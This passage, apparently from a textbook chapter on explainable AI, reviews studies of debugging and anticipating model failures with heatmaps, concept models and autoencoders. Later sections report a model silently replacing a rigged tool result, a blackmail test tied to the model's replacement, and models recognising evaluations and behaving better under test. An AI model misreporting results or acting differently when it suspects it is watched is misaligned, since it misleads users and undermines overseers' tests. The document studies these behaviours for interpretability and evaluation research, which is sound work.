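5. Check that the repair did no other harm. The new model might refuse people who have held two jobs for ten years and always repaid their debts.

Explanations mainly help an engineer form a hypothesis and locate the fault. An attribution for the defaulters would show that income had pushed their scores up, so the engineer would know to look at income. It would not show that there are two kinds of income, because the model has no input that distinguishes them. The engineer still has to run the model and count its errors to reproduce the fault and check for harm. Some methods also use the explanation to repair the model, by letting a person delete part of what the model relies on.

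The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* reported in 2023 that its writers had not yet seen a successful use of explainable AI for debugging and knew of no successful tool that specialised in it. A convincing counterexample would need a real fault, an explanation that led someone to the cause, and a repaired model that performs better. It should also give some reason to think that reading the data or running a few tests would not have found the fault just as fast.

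### Faults planted on purpose

In *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020) deliberately broke image classifiers so that they knew the cause of each failure, then tested whether 15 attribution methods revealed it. They sorted faults by whether they enter through the training data, the model's parameters, or the inputs it receives in use.

The experimenters created one of the data faults, a shortcut, by placing every bird in the training set on a sky and every dog in a bamboo forest. The network learned the backgrounds so well that it predicted the matching animal for 97% of pictures of sky or bamboo with no animal in them. The heatmaps showed this reliance on the background. Those from the 15 methods scored between 0.78 and 0.98 for similarity to a reference made from the heatmap of the background alone, where 1 means identical.

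For the other data fault, the experimenters gave wrong labels to 10% of the training images. They then compared heatmaps of the same image from two networks, one trained on it with the right label and the other with the wrong label. The similarity was between 0.73 and 0.99, so the heatmaps were little help in finding the wrong labels. A heatmap shows where in the image a network found its evidence, and a dog fills the same part of the image whatever its label. It would have been easier to check by eye the images where the network's prediction differed from the training label. These made up 6.8% of the training set, and they would probably have included many of the wrongly labeled images.

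To damage the parameters, Adebayo and colleagues reset some layers to random values, as a coding mistake might. Heatmaps from Guided Backpropagation and several related methods did not reveal the damage, as in the 2018 sanity checks. For the input fault, they gave pictures of clothing to networks trained on other things, such as handwritten digits. Many of the heatmaps looked much like those from a network trained on clothing, so someone comparing them by eye could easily have missed the fault, although most methods ranked the pixels in nearly unrelated orders for the two networks. Either fault can be detected without a heatmap, from a few of the network's wrong answers.

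In one study, 54 participants acted as quality testers at a company that sells dog-breed classifiers. They saw photographs, the model's predictions and heatmaps, and rated from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely") whether they would recommend the model for sale. They rejected the models with wrong labels, random parameters or unfamiliar breeds, and mostly gave the wrong predictions as their reason.

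The shortcut was harder, because a model that relies on the background can name the breed correctly as long as the backgrounds match. The median ratings were:

| Heatmap method | Sound model | Model with a shortcut |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 4 | 2 |
| SmoothGrad (averages gradients over noisy copies) | 4 | 2 |
| Integrated Gradients | 3 | 3 |

Most participants noticed that the heatmap did not highlight the part of the image they expected, but some recommended the model anyway. With Integrated Gradients, the median rating did not distinguish the faulty model from the sound one. Adebayo and colleagues caution that most people can judge a prediction about dogs for themselves, and might rely more on heatmaps in an unfamiliar field.

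*Trustworthy Machine Learning* describes a later experiment with a similar pattern. Participants studied heatmaps and then predicted a model's answers to new pictures. The heatmaps helped when the model relied on a bias, such as snow in the background, to tell huskies from wolves. On a set of ImageNet pictures, half of which the model had misclassified, participants did no better with any explanation method than with no explanation.

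So heatmaps are most promising for finding shortcuts that occupy a visible part of the image. Adebayo and colleagues confirmed the network's reliance on the background by showing it empty backgrounds. That test would have found the shortcut without a heatmap, but an engineer would only think to run it after suspecting the background, which a heatmap can prompt them to do.

### Removing a concept and retraining

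A concept bottleneck model has an explanation built in. Its first part scores a picture for a list of concepts, such as "hooked beak" or "forest", and its second part computes the answer from those scores alone. A person can read the list and remove any concept that should not affect the answer. *Debugging Concept Bottleneck Models through Removal and Retraining* (Enouen and Galhotra, 2025) tests whether this repairs the model.

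The experiments used two image datasets with known shortcuts and two types of model. In Waterbirds, most waterbirds appear over water and most landbirds over land. In MetaShift, the task is to tell cats from dogs, and the misleading clue is whether the scene is indoors or outdoors. PIP-Net learns between 100 and 200 concepts and shows each as a set of image patches, while Post-hoc CBM uses about 10 to 30 named concepts.

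Six computer science graduate students marked the concepts they considered misleading, which were mostly backgrounds. They largely agreed about PIP-Net's patches (98% on Waterbirds and 82% on MetaShift) but agreed much less about the named concepts (51% and 45%).

Removing the marked concepts was not enough, because some of the remaining concepts still carried information about the background, and a model that had relied heavily on backgrounds had little else to use. Ordinary retraining brought the shortcut back. For example, after "harbor", "beach" and "lake" were removed, one model learned to recognise waterbirds by "water".

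Enouen and Galhotra's method, CBDebug, therefore changes the training data as well. It first runs the old model over every training picture and records the scores for the unwanted concepts. These serve as rough labels for the background, which nobody has to write by hand. Next, it makes a copy of the data in which it shuffles the bird labels at random, so that they no longer have anything to do with the background. It trains a small classifier to tell the shuffled data from the real data, and gives each picture the weight

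u = η / (1 − η)

where η is the classifier's estimate of the probability that this combination of label and concept scores came from the shuffled data. Combinations that would be common without the shortcut but are rare in the real data get large weights.

The 4,795 Waterbirds training pictures contain 1,113 waterbirds and 3,554 land backgrounds. If bird type and background were unrelated, there would be about 1,113 × 3,554 / 4,795 = 825 waterbirds on land. There are only 56, so with perfect background labels each of those pictures should get a weight of 825 / 56 = 14.7. The last column gives the average weights that CBDebug assigned from one student's marks.

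| Kind of picture | Number | Weight with perfect labels | Weight assigned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landbird on land | 3,498 | 0.8 | 1.1 |
| Landbird on water | 184 | 5.2 | 2.9 |
| Waterbird on land | 56 | 14.7 | 7.1 |
| Waterbird on water | 1,057 | 0.3 | 0.6 |

The assigned weights correct only part of the imbalance. CBDebug also alters pictures with low weights, for example by adding bamboo to a picture of a waterbird on water while keeping the label "waterbird". It then retrains the model on the altered and reweighted pictures.

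The next table shows the percentage of correct answers in whichever group the model served worst, such as waterbirds on land.

| Model and data | Original | Concepts removed | Removed, then ordinary retraining | CBDebug |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PIP-Net, Waterbirds | 71.9 | 74.4 | 72.5 | 79.4 |
| PIP-Net, MetaShift | 52.4 | 55.0 | 53.3 | 57.3 |
| Post-hoc CBM, Waterbirds | 25.8 | 13.9 | 33.2 | 51.9 |
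| Post-hoc CBM, MetaShift | 84.5 | 73.9 | 84.4 | 89.3 |

CBDebug raised the worst group's accuracy in all four cases, and average accuracy also rose, sometimes slightly and sometimes substantially. The largest gain is the least certain, since the standard deviation across the six sessions was 16 points. Another experiment shows why it matters to check for other harm. Enouen and Galhotra had the language model GPT-3.5 mark the misleading concepts in a classifier that had used gender as a clue to whether hair was blond or dark. Accuracy in the worst group rose from 9% to 51%, but average accuracy fell from 76% to 69%. Whether that repair is successful depends on what the classifier is used for.

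These experiments partly answer the textbook, since they end in retrained models with measured gains. But the shortcuts were already well known, and the students were instructed to look for them. An engineer could also have sorted a few hundred test pictures by background and seen the gap in accuracy directly.

Learning from Failure, an automatic repair method, did fairly well without anyone reading concepts. It gives more weight to training examples that look hard for a deliberately biased model. With PIP-Net, its accuracy on the worst group reached 75.4% on Waterbirds and 56.0% on MetaShift. Its gain was about half of CBDebug's on Waterbirds and nearly three-quarters of it on MetaShift. The human marks used in CBDebug added a few points and let the expert choose which clues to keep.

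### Searching two million features

A list of 30 concepts can be enough for a bird classifier. The nearest equivalent for a language model is the list of features from a sparse autoencoder, which can have as many as two million entries, far too many for anyone to read. *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution* (Dupre la Tour and Mossing, 2025) describes how researchers at OpenAI narrow such a list.

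They collect pairs of replies to the same prompt, one bad and one acceptable. For each feature, they want to know how much less likely the bad reply would have been if the feature had been at its average level. An exact answer requires a separate run of the model for every feature, so they estimate it:

attribution ≈ −(slope of the loss with respect to the feature) × (feature's level − its average level)

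The loss is low when the model assigns the reply a high probability. The average level serves as the baseline. They compute the same quantity for the acceptable reply, subtract it, and keep the 100 features with the largest differences. Then they test those features by steering, which means raising or lowering a feature while the model writes.

The first case was a model that, after further training on inaccurate health information, also began to misbehave on unrelated subjects. The second was a model that sometimes endorsed a user's beliefs when it should not have. The same feature, which responds to outrage and extreme rhetoric, ranked highest in both cases. Strengthening it in models without these faults increased misaligned replies by 53% and undue endorsement by 40%.

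Steering gives good evidence that the feature influences the behaviour, but it does not locate the fault in the training. Dupre la Tour and Mossing do not retrain either model. In the health case, anyone who read the training data would have seen that the advice was wrong, but would not have seen why the damage spread so far.

### Turning activations into text

The OpenAI method needs examples of the bad behaviour next to acceptable ones. Engineers often have only a few strange outputs and no idea what to compare them with. The natural language autoencoder, which Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, introduced in May 2026, is meant for this situation. This is the method, mentioned earlier, in which one model (the verbaliser) describes an activation and another (the reconstructor) rebuilds it from the description. Both start as copies of the target, the model under study, which itself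 stays unchanged. Training repeats four steps:

1. The target reads some text, and the program records its activation h at one token (a word or piece of a word), usually from a layer about two-thirds of the way through the network.
2. The verbaliser receives h in place of a word in its prompt and writes a description of less than 500 tokens.
3. The reconstructor receives only the description and produces its own version of the activation, ĥ.
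4. The program computes the squared distance between h and ĥ. It adjusts the reconstructor to reduce this distance, and uses reinforcement learning, or training by reward, to make the verbaliser favour descriptions that lead to small distances.

The formula for the reconstruction error, and the score that researchers derive from it, are

error = average of ‖h − ĥ‖²

variance explained = 1 − error / (average of ‖h − h̄‖²)

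where h̄ is the average activation. A reconstructor that always guessed the average would score 0, and a perfect one would score 1. If guessing the average gives an error of 0.50 and the autoencoder's error is 0.15, the variance explained is 1 − 0.15 / 0.50 = 0.70.

The formula does not require the description to be readable. In early runs that started from plain copies of the model, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues sometimes got garbled text even as the score improved. They now first train both copies on summaries by another Claude model, which was asked what a language model would be "thinking about" at a given point in a text. This gives a score of 0.3 to 0.4, and the main training raises it to between 0.6 and 0.8.

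The two copies could develop a private code, with descriptions that look like English but carry their information in some other way. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested for this by paraphrasing the descriptions, shuffling their points and translating them into French. The score dropped only a little, so most of the information seems to lie in the ordinary meaning of the words.

### Russian replies to English prompts

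Early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English messages in other languages, such as Russian, Arabic or Korean. In one example, the model replied in Russian to a distressed user who had written in English that they were drinking vodka at three in the morning while their mother slept in the next room.

The mention of vodka does not seem to have caused the switch to Russian. The descriptions of the activations referred to Russian from the word "next" onwards, before "vodka" appeared, and the model still answered in Russian when the researchers changed "vodka" to "champagne". According to Anthropic's system card for the model, a report on its testing published in February 2026, a sparse-autoencoder feature for Russia also became active at the word "next". The researchers examined five conversations, each with a switch to a different language. In all five, the descriptions mentioned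 the coming language long before the model wrote in it and mentioned other foreign languages much less.

This suggested that the model had learned to look for signs of a user's native language. It could have learned this if someone had translated foreign prompts in the training data into English but left the replies in the original language. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues searched the data and found such pairs.

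This is the best answer so far to the textbook's claim, because the fault was real and arose by accident in a commercial model. But the published account ends with the discovery of the faulty training pairs. Removing them, retraining the model and seeing it reply in English again would have confirmed the cause and completed the repair.

The autoencoder was probably not the fastest way to find the cause, either. When a model answers English prompts in Russian, a natural first step is to search the training data for English prompts with Russian answers. Software that identifies languages could list them quickly, though someone would have to exclude legitimate translation exercises. The descriptions did add the idea that the prompts were translations, which explains why the model switched languages for only some users.

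Researchers have made similar discoveries by reading training data, without a puzzling output to start from. *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) used autoencoder features, an interpretability tool, to sort through data from the last stages of training of Tulu-3, an openly available language model. It found mathematics prompts in a special format whose answers contained the phrase "I hope it is correct", and the model had learned to add the phrase when it saw that format. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had AI agents audit a deliberately misaligned model, and agents that could search only its earliest training data did well without the natural language autoencoder.

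Data searches require access to the training data, which outside researchers rarely have for commercial models, and some idea of what to search for. They also work badly when no particular set of examples is responsible for the fault.

### Invented details

The descriptions often contain false statements. For a rhyme about a carrot, one description quoted the phrase "Wearing my white jacket", which appeared nowhere in the text. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had a smaller model, Claude Haiku 4.5, extract every claim the descriptions made about the input text and check it against that text. The rate of false claims was substantial and stayed roughly level throughout training.

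General claims were more reliable than specific ones. Given a passage on Korean historical records, the autoencoder identified the subject but named a chronicle the passage didn't mention. Claims were also more likely to be true if they recurred at several neighbouring tokens. Deleting a true claim from a description hurt the reconstruction more than deleting a false one, but this difference was too noisy to show whether a particular claim was true. The researchers therefore read the descriptions for recurring themes and relied little on any one detail.

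A reader can check the claims discussed so far against the text. A claim such as "the user is Russian" is about the model's processing, so there is no original to compare it with. The verbaliser is itself a capable language model, so it could infer something plausible that the activation doesn't contain.

Researchers can test such a claim by editing it and checking whether the target's behaviour changes. In the carrot rhyme, the description of the target's activation at the end of the first line indicated that the model was planning to end the next line with "rabbit". The researchers replaced the rabbit with a mouse throughout the description, turned both versions back into activations, and added the difference to the target's activation at that point. The model then ended the couplet with "mouse" or a rhyme for it about half the time, sometimes in broken verse. This is decent evidence that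 the description captured a real plan, but such a test takes far more work than reading the description.

The method is also limited by the computation it requires. Its main training for Gemma-3-27B, an open model from Google, took a day and a half on 16 high-end processors. The verbaliser writes hundreds of tokens about each activation, so describing every token of a conversation becomes impractical beyond about ten thousand tokens, and an engineer with a longer record has to choose which parts to examine.

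### A tool result that the model replaced

In the other case from the testing of Claude Opus 4.6, a description that sounded like a diagnosis could have led to the wrong repair. The researchers gave the model an arithmetic problem whose answer was 491 and told it to use a code tool, which they had rigged to return 492. The model told the user the answer was 491 and did not mention the conflict. In other tests, it also tended to replace surprising tool results with the ones it expected.

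Sparse-autoencoder features related to bugs and deception were active, so Anthropic first investigated whether the model was misreporting the tool's result to deceive. The researchers then computed an attribution graph, a map of which features influenced one another and the final output. It showed two competing features. The feature for "ends in 92" came from the tool's result. The feature for "ends in 91" had the stronger influence and came from an answer the model had worked out while reading the question.

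The natural language autoencoder's descriptions were compatible with this, mentioning deception only at the token where the model gave the wrong report. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues take this to mean that the model registered the discrepancy as it wrote, without having planned to mislead anyone. The features and the descriptions correctly indicated that deception was represented somewhere in the network, but a reader who looked no further would have mistaken it for the cause of the wrong report.

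The repair depends on the cause. If the model had been trying to deceive users, an engineer would have to look for whatever in its training rewarded deceit. If an early answer merely outweighs the tool's result, training on examples where the two conflict might be enough. The published accounts explain the fault but do not describe a repair.

Reading the training data would probably not have helped much here, since there was no particular kind of bad example to look for, but a behavioural test might have. An engineer could make the tool return wrong answers to problems too hard for the model to solve while reading the question. If the model then passed on those answers, that would support the explanation from the attribution graph. If it still replaced them, the suspicion of deceit would be harder to dismiss. The test needs no access to activations, though the idea of what to vary came from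 the attribution graph.

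## Anticipating failures before deployment

Debugging starts from an error that somebody has seen. Before a release, there may be no error to look at because the model scores well on its tests, but developers still need to anticipate what will go wrong in use. An explanation helps with this only if it reveals a fault while the model is still giving the right answers.

Suppose the bank replaces its loan formula with a model that also uses the branch where each person applied. One branch has mostly served long-standing customers who nearly always repaid, so the model learns to treat applying there as a sign that someone will repay. The test files come from the same branches and years, so this shortcut improves the test score. The shortcut fails when the bank sends all its online applications through that branch.

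Good test scores can also hide data leakage, which occurs when the training data contain information that nobody will have at the time of the prediction. In the police example from Amarasinghe and colleagues, an incident's record may include the verdict on whether the officer's conduct was justified, which comes long after the incident. A model trained on the whole record would do well in testing but lose its most useful information once deployed. An explanation that ranked the status of the case as very important could alert the developer to the leak.

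The argument for using explanations in this way has three premises:

1. The model relies on a shortcut.
2. An explanation shows this reliance.
3. A person who sees the explanation recognises that the shortcut will fail in use.

An explanation prevents a failure only if all three conditions hold for the same model. It can also cause a false alarm if it points to a pattern the model does not use.

### Asthma and pneumonia

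In the mid-1990s, a large research project trained models to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the others at home. Caruana, Lou and colleagues (2015) describe in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* why the project decided against its most accurate models, which were neural networks. On one dataset, the networks had an AUC of 0.86, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression, a much simpler method. The AUC is the chance that a model assigns a higher risk to a randomly chosen patient who died than to a randomly chosen survivor, so guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect model scores 1.

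The warning came from a different model, made up of readable rules. One rule assigned patients with asthma a lower risk of dying. This matched the data because hospitals usually sent asthmatic patients with pneumonia straight to intensive care, where treatment was so effective that they died less often than other patients. A hospital that used the model to decide whom to send home would have withheld the treatment that lowered their risk.

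Tests on past patients could not have exposed this problem. The asthmatic patients in the test set had also received intensive care, so the model's prediction that they would survive was correct. Records from a second hospital with the same practice would have given the same result. A clinical trial of the kind London has in mind might have exposed the problem, but only after doctors had sent asthmatic patients home.

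The researchers assumed that the neural networks had learned the same pattern, though they could not see it. They knew several ways to correct how the networks handled asthma, but they rejected the networks because they couldn't tell what else needed correcting. Pregnant women, for example, might also have received more intensive care and so looked safer than they were.

Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues used data on 14,199 of these patients to train a model that is both accurate and readable:

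score = β₀ + Σ fⱼ(xⱼ) + Σ fᵢⱼ(xᵢ, xⱼ)

Here β₀ is a constant, each fⱼ is a curve for one input, such as age, and each fᵢⱼ is a heatmap for a pair of inputs. With 46 inputs and 10 pairs, the whole model is 56 graphs. Its AUC was 0.858, slightly higher than that of logistic regression (0.843) and random forests (0.846), which combine many decision trees. One graph showed that asthma lowered the predicted risk, and an expert could delete or redraw that graph.

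Other graphs showed that chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain also lowered the predicted risk, and Caruana and colleagues suspect the same cause. According to *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, nobody noticed the chest-pain pattern in the 1990s because the rule-based model had not learned it. The rules therefore did not show everything the neural networks might have learned from the same data.

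This case supports all three premises, but the conditions were favourable. The graphs are the model, so they cannot misdescribe it, and any doctor would find the asthma rule suspicious. Other patterns are harder to judge. The model also predicted a lower risk for patients without a blood urea nitrogen measurement, probably because doctors don't order the test for people who look healthy. A missing measurement helps predict risk as long as doctors keep ordering the test in the same way, and the graph cannot show whether they will.

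### X-ray models that read hospital markings

Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, several research groups reported neural networks that could detect the disease in chest X-rays. In *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020) built similar networks from similar data. Their 408 X-rays showing COVID-19 came from scientific publications and websites, while the 112,120 without it came from a single American hospital. A network could therefore learn to treat any consistent difference between the sources as a sign of the disease.

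DeGrave and colleagues tested these networks on X-rays from the Valencia region of Spain, then trained other networks on the Spanish images and tested them on the first collection. They report AUCs of about 0.99 on new images from the training sources, but only 0.70 and 0.76 on images from the other collection. Guessing scores 0.5, so the networks lost roughly half their advantage over guessing, or slightly more.

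Heatmaps suggested why. Some highlighted the lungs, but many highlighted the letters that mark the left or right side of the body, arrows added for publication, or the corners of the image. DeGrave and colleagues then tested whether the networks used the letters by copying one from the X-ray of a patient with COVID-19 onto the X-ray of a patient without it. The predicted probability of disease rose from about one in a million to about 50%. Only about four of 1,000 random patches of the same size had a larger effect.

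The experiment confirms that the network relied on the marker, and a radiologist would know that a letter on the film is not a sign of disease. But there were warnings before the heatmaps. The fall in AUC had shown that the networks would fail elsewhere, and the researchers had suspected a shortcut because of how the data were put together, according to a news report from the University of Washington's Allen School (2021). The difference in markers was also visible without any model, in an average of all the images from each source. *A Pipeline for Automated Quality Control of Chest Radiographs* recommends checking the data for such differences before building a model.

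DeGrave and colleagues reply, reasonably, that tests at new hospitals can miss shortcuts that also work there. For instance, their networks could recognise a patient's sex at both the old and new hospitals. If more men than women had COVID-19 in both places, a network could score well at the new hospital by using sex as a clue. Patients' positions in the images also differed in similar ways in both collections, so some of the remaining AUC of 0.70 to 0.76 may come from shortcuts.

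They conclude that explainable AI should be a prerequisite for using such models in hospitals. But heatmaps alone would be a weak safeguard. Janizek told the Allen School that a system may seem to behave well on a handful of X-rays, and that the problems become clear only after looking at many. Some shortcuts are also hard to see. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* (Zhang, Griner and colleagues, 2023) shows that image contrast and sharpness, which depend on the X-ray equipment, can serve as shortcuts. Heatmaps are poorly suited to revealing them because a heatmap marks locations, and contrast is a property of the whole image.

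### Shortcuts that nobody suspects

In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) tested how well explanations work when users, unlike the X-ray researchers, don't know even roughly what they are looking for. They trained networks to estimate bone age from X-rays of hands, grade arthritis from X-rays of knees, and recognise dog breeds. For each task, they added a shortcut to the training images of one class: a hospital tag, a pattern of stripes or a blurred background.

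Adebayo and colleagues classed a network as faulty if adding the shortcut to other images made it switch to the associated class more than 85% of the time, and as sound if this happened less than 10% of the time. They then compared three kinds of explanation: heatmaps; TCAV, which measures how strongly a prediction depends on a concept that the user defines with example images; and lists of the most influential training examples.

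When the image contained the hospital tag, heatmaps from the faulty bone-age network scored 0.65 to 0.81 out of 1 for similarity to a reference that highlighted only the tag. Heatmaps from the sound network scored 0.46 to 0.61 against the same reference, so they often highlighted the tag even though the network ignored it. An engineer who treated every highlighted tag as evidence of a shortcut would reject sound models. None of the heatmap methods reliably revealed the blurred background.

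A heatmap can't highlight the tag if none of the available images contain it. TCAV can test for the tag only if the user thinks to supply images of tags, and influential training examples can reveal it only if the user starts from a tagged image. In each case, the user needs to suspect the tag before the explanation can show it.

In one experiment, 200 participants rated dog-breed models from 1 (would definitely not recommend for use) to 5 (definitely would). About half of them had trained a machine learning model before. The researchers warned one randomly chosen group about possible shortcuts and did not warn the other. The table gives the median ratings.

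| Explanation | Sound model, no warning | Sound model, warning | Faulty model, no warning | Faulty model, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| Heatmap (SmoothGrad) | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Concept scores (TCAV) | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training examples | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

These are ratings of the model, not counts of how many people found the shortcut. Among participants who had no warning, every kind of explanation lowered the faulty model's rating from 4 to 3. The change was statistically significant, but 3 is the middle of the scale, and participants who saw influential examples also gave the sound model a 3. Only participants who had a warning and saw concept scores gave the faulty model a negative rating. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that none of the methods is effective against unknown shortcuts. That is slightly too strong, because heatmaps and concept scores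 made unwarned participants doubt the faulty model more than the sound one, though hardly enough to stop a release.

*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) argues that some explanation methods may be effective for detecting unknown shortcuts, and proposes a way to score how well a method detects them. A high score would not show whether a person using the method would notice the shortcut.

An engineer who already suspects that a model relies on the hospital tag can test this directly by pasting the tag onto a few images. Explanations therefore matter most when the engineer has no such suspicion, which is where heatmaps did worst. The readable pneumonia model did better because its graphs covered every input, including chest pain, whether or not anyone had thought to check it.

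### Predicting answers to new inputs

Even an explanation that doesn't identify a shortcut might help people anticipate failures by giving them a sense of how the model will behave. Researchers test this with simulation studies, in which someone tries to predict the model's outputs. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) distinguishes two versions. In forward simulation, the predictor sees an input and its explanation and guesses the output. In counterfactual simulation, the predictor sees an input, its output and the explanation, then guesses the output for a changed input. Counterfactual simulation is closer to anticipating failures, because nobody has explanations for inputs the model has not yet received.

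Adebayo and colleagues cite a 2020 study by Alqaraawi and colleagues in which heatmaps improved people's understanding of an image classifier but gave them limited help in predicting its output for new images.

Language models' explanations of their own answers do somewhat better. In an experiment by Mayne and colleagues, these explanations raised the accuracy of other language models' predictions by between 3.8 and 10.8 percentage points. Explanations that misled all five predictors were about twice as common in the smallest models as in the larger ones. When the task was to predict people's income, a misleading explanation was about 1.4 times as likely if the changed details included education, while changes in sex or race made no difference. The misleading explanations seem to come from the models' trouble describing how they used an important factor, rather than from hiding a bias.

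A developer who relied on such explanations would predict more of the model's behaviour than one who did not, but would sometimes be confidently wrong. The changed inputs differed from the originals in at most two details, so the study provides little evidence about inputs unlike those tested.

In the newest work of this kind, *Would this change your answer?* by Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), an AI agent searches a model's responses in ordinary conversations for unexpected behaviour, proposes causes, and tests each one by editing the prompt and collecting 30 new responses. For example, Google's Gemma-3-27B misread a short program in 26 of 30 responses. It answered that a function called with the numbers 10 and 2 would return values from 2 to 9, when the correct range is 2 to 11. After the agent renamed the function's inputs from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", the error appeared in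 only one of 30 responses.

Karvonen and colleagues then asked a second agent to predict whether an edit would change the behaviour. They used only cases where the edit had changed how often the behaviour occurred by at least 50 percentage points or by no more than 15. The agent saw the conversation and could consult one of three tools that read the model's activations: a sparse autoencoder, a natural language autoencoder, or an activation oracle (a model trained to answer questions about activations).

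None of the tools improved the predictions. This was true for two target models and for predictors from three companies. It was also true after another model worked overnight to improve how the agent used the tools. The tools changed the agent's answers, but made them worse about as often as better. Their outputs usually mentioned both the edited detail and the behaviour, but not as cause and effect. The natural language autoencoder's output described such a causal link for only 0.6% of the edits that changed the behaviour.

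This is strong evidence against using these tools to predict how a model will respond to a changed prompt, though people might use them differently from AI agents. The same tools have helped agents find behaviours that researchers planted in models. Running the edits worked well, and a full investigation cost one or two dollars. A developer with access to the model can therefore look for failures by experiment, at least for the kinds of prompt they can collect before release.

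### When the model recognises the test

All of these tests rely on a model behaving in testing as it will in use. A language model may recognise that it is being tested, which researchers call evaluation awareness, and behave better than it otherwise would. A good result then predicts less about its behaviour in use. A model sometimes states in its chain of thought that it suspects a test, but it could also suspect one without writing that down.

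In one of Anthropic's tests, Claude discovers that an engineer who plans to replace it is having an affair, and Anthropic checks whether Claude will resort to blackmail. In one run, Claude Opus 4.6 declined to blackmail the engineer and did not mention being tested. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used their natural language autoencoder to describe the model's activations in words, and one description read "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me".

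To measure how often this happens, they chose 50 random tokens from the model's responses in each transcript and generated a description of the activation at each one. A language model then judged the descriptions and flagged the transcript if any of them referred to a test. Its judgments matched those of two of the researchers on 97% of the 186 descriptions they graded by hand. The rates below come from their paper and Anthropic's summary of it.

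| Transcripts | Share flagged |
|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark | 26% |
| Test for destructive actions while coding | 16% |
| Anthropic's own use of Claude Code, its coding tool | 4% (2 of 50) |
| Ordinary use of claude.ai, from users who had opted in | under 1% |

Both flagged Claude Code conversations were about designing evaluations. The rate was above 5% on ten of 16 tests, and on seven of those ten the model never mentioned a suspicion.

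The percentages depend heavily on the procedure, including the number of descriptions per transcript. If references to a test were scattered at random, a rate of 26% with 50 descriptions per transcript would mean that about 0.6% of descriptions contained one, and using 100 descriptions would have raised the rate to about 45%. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore use the figures only to compare tests or conditions, and warn that 20% does not mean the model believes it is in a test 20% of the time.

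Nobody can observe what the model believes, so there is no ground truth for these measurements. The researchers instead checked whether the rate moved in the expected direction when they changed something that should affect the model's suspicion:

- They compared tests with real use. The rate was generally higher on the tests.
- They steered the model's activations towards or away from a pattern associated with being tested. On all six tests in the main experiment, the rate rose or fell accordingly.
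- They had Claude rewrite the prompts of 11 tests to sound more realistic. The rate fell or stayed the same on all of them, though several of the differences were small enough to be chance.

Each check has a weakness. Test prompts look different from ordinary messages, so the autoencoder might be detecting the format of an exam question rather than a belief about being tested. Steering inserts the pattern that the autoencoder then reads, so this check shows that the autoencoder can detect the pattern but not that the pattern amounts to a suspicion. Together, the checks still make it likely that the method detects something related to evaluation awareness. A simpler method is to ask the model afterwards whether the transcript came from a test, but the model might then notice clues it had missed while responding, or answer dishonestly.

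A good test result is weaker evidence if the model recognised some of the runs as tests, and the method for detecting this may miss some of them. Suppose a model takes no destructive action in 100 runs. If every run is informative, the true rate in use is probably below 3% (the 95% upper limit is roughly 3 divided by the number of runs). Discarding 16 runs flagged because the model seemed to suspect a test raises the limit only to 3.6%, but this assumes that the model suspected nothing in the other 84. If it had recognised all 100 runs as tests, they would give no such limit for its behaviour in use. On the blackmail test, the autoencoder flagged fewer transcripts than the model's own written statements did, apparently because 50 tokens are a small sample of a response thousands of tokens long.

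The rates also don't show whether recognising a test changed what the model did. To find out, a developer would have to compare its actions on the original and the more realistic prompts, or with its suspicion of being tested steered up and down.

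## Deciding whether to rely on an output

After a model is released, its users deal with one output at a time. A loan officer who sees a score of 8 can refuse the loan, check the file or overrule the model. If the officer knows only that the model is right 80% of the time, they should be 80% confident in every score. More generally, confidence in an output is justified if it matches how often outputs backed by the same evidence are right.

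An explanation can add evidence about the individual case. Suppose the attribution shows that a debt of 15 lowered the score, and the officer knows that the applicant paid off part of it last week. The officer has good reason to doubt this score of 8, but no new reason to doubt the model's other scores.

### Trust, trustworthiness and reliance

Trust is an attitude towards a system, while reliance is something people do. A doctor in a hurry may rely on a system she doesn't trust. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) takes this distinction from research on how people work with machines. Trustworthiness is a property of the system. If a bank adds a well-written explanation to every score, its officers may trust the model more, but the scores are no more accurate. In a 2021 paper on formalising trust in AI, Alon Jacovi and colleagues call trust warranted only if it results from the system's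 trustworthiness.

Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, classify reliance by what a person does with right and wrong outputs:

| | Person accepts the output | Person rejects the output |
|---|---|---|
| Output is right | Appropriate reliance | Under-reliance |
| Output is wrong | Over-reliance | Appropriate reliance |

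An experiment has to report how often people accept right outputs and how often they accept wrong ones, because people can avoid under-relying by accepting everything or avoid over-relying by rejecting everything. If an explanation raises both acceptance rates equally, it has only made people more compliant.

Many researchers instead ask participants how much they trust the system. In *Explaining AI Without Code*, Abarca, Carvallo and colleagues (2026) had 20 people use three explanation methods in a program for building models without writing code. The median rating was 5 out of 5 for usefulness and accuracy, and 4 for trust. The researchers did not test whether the explanations helped anyone tell right predictions from wrong ones.

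People can rate explanations highly even when the answers are wrong. Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, asked participants to rate on a seven-point scale how well a language model had justified its answer. Adding an explanation raised the average rating from 2.6 to 5.5 when the answer was right, and from 2.8 to 5.5 when it was wrong. A developer who relied only on these ratings can therefore overestimate how well the explanations work.

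### Accepting good and bad advice alike

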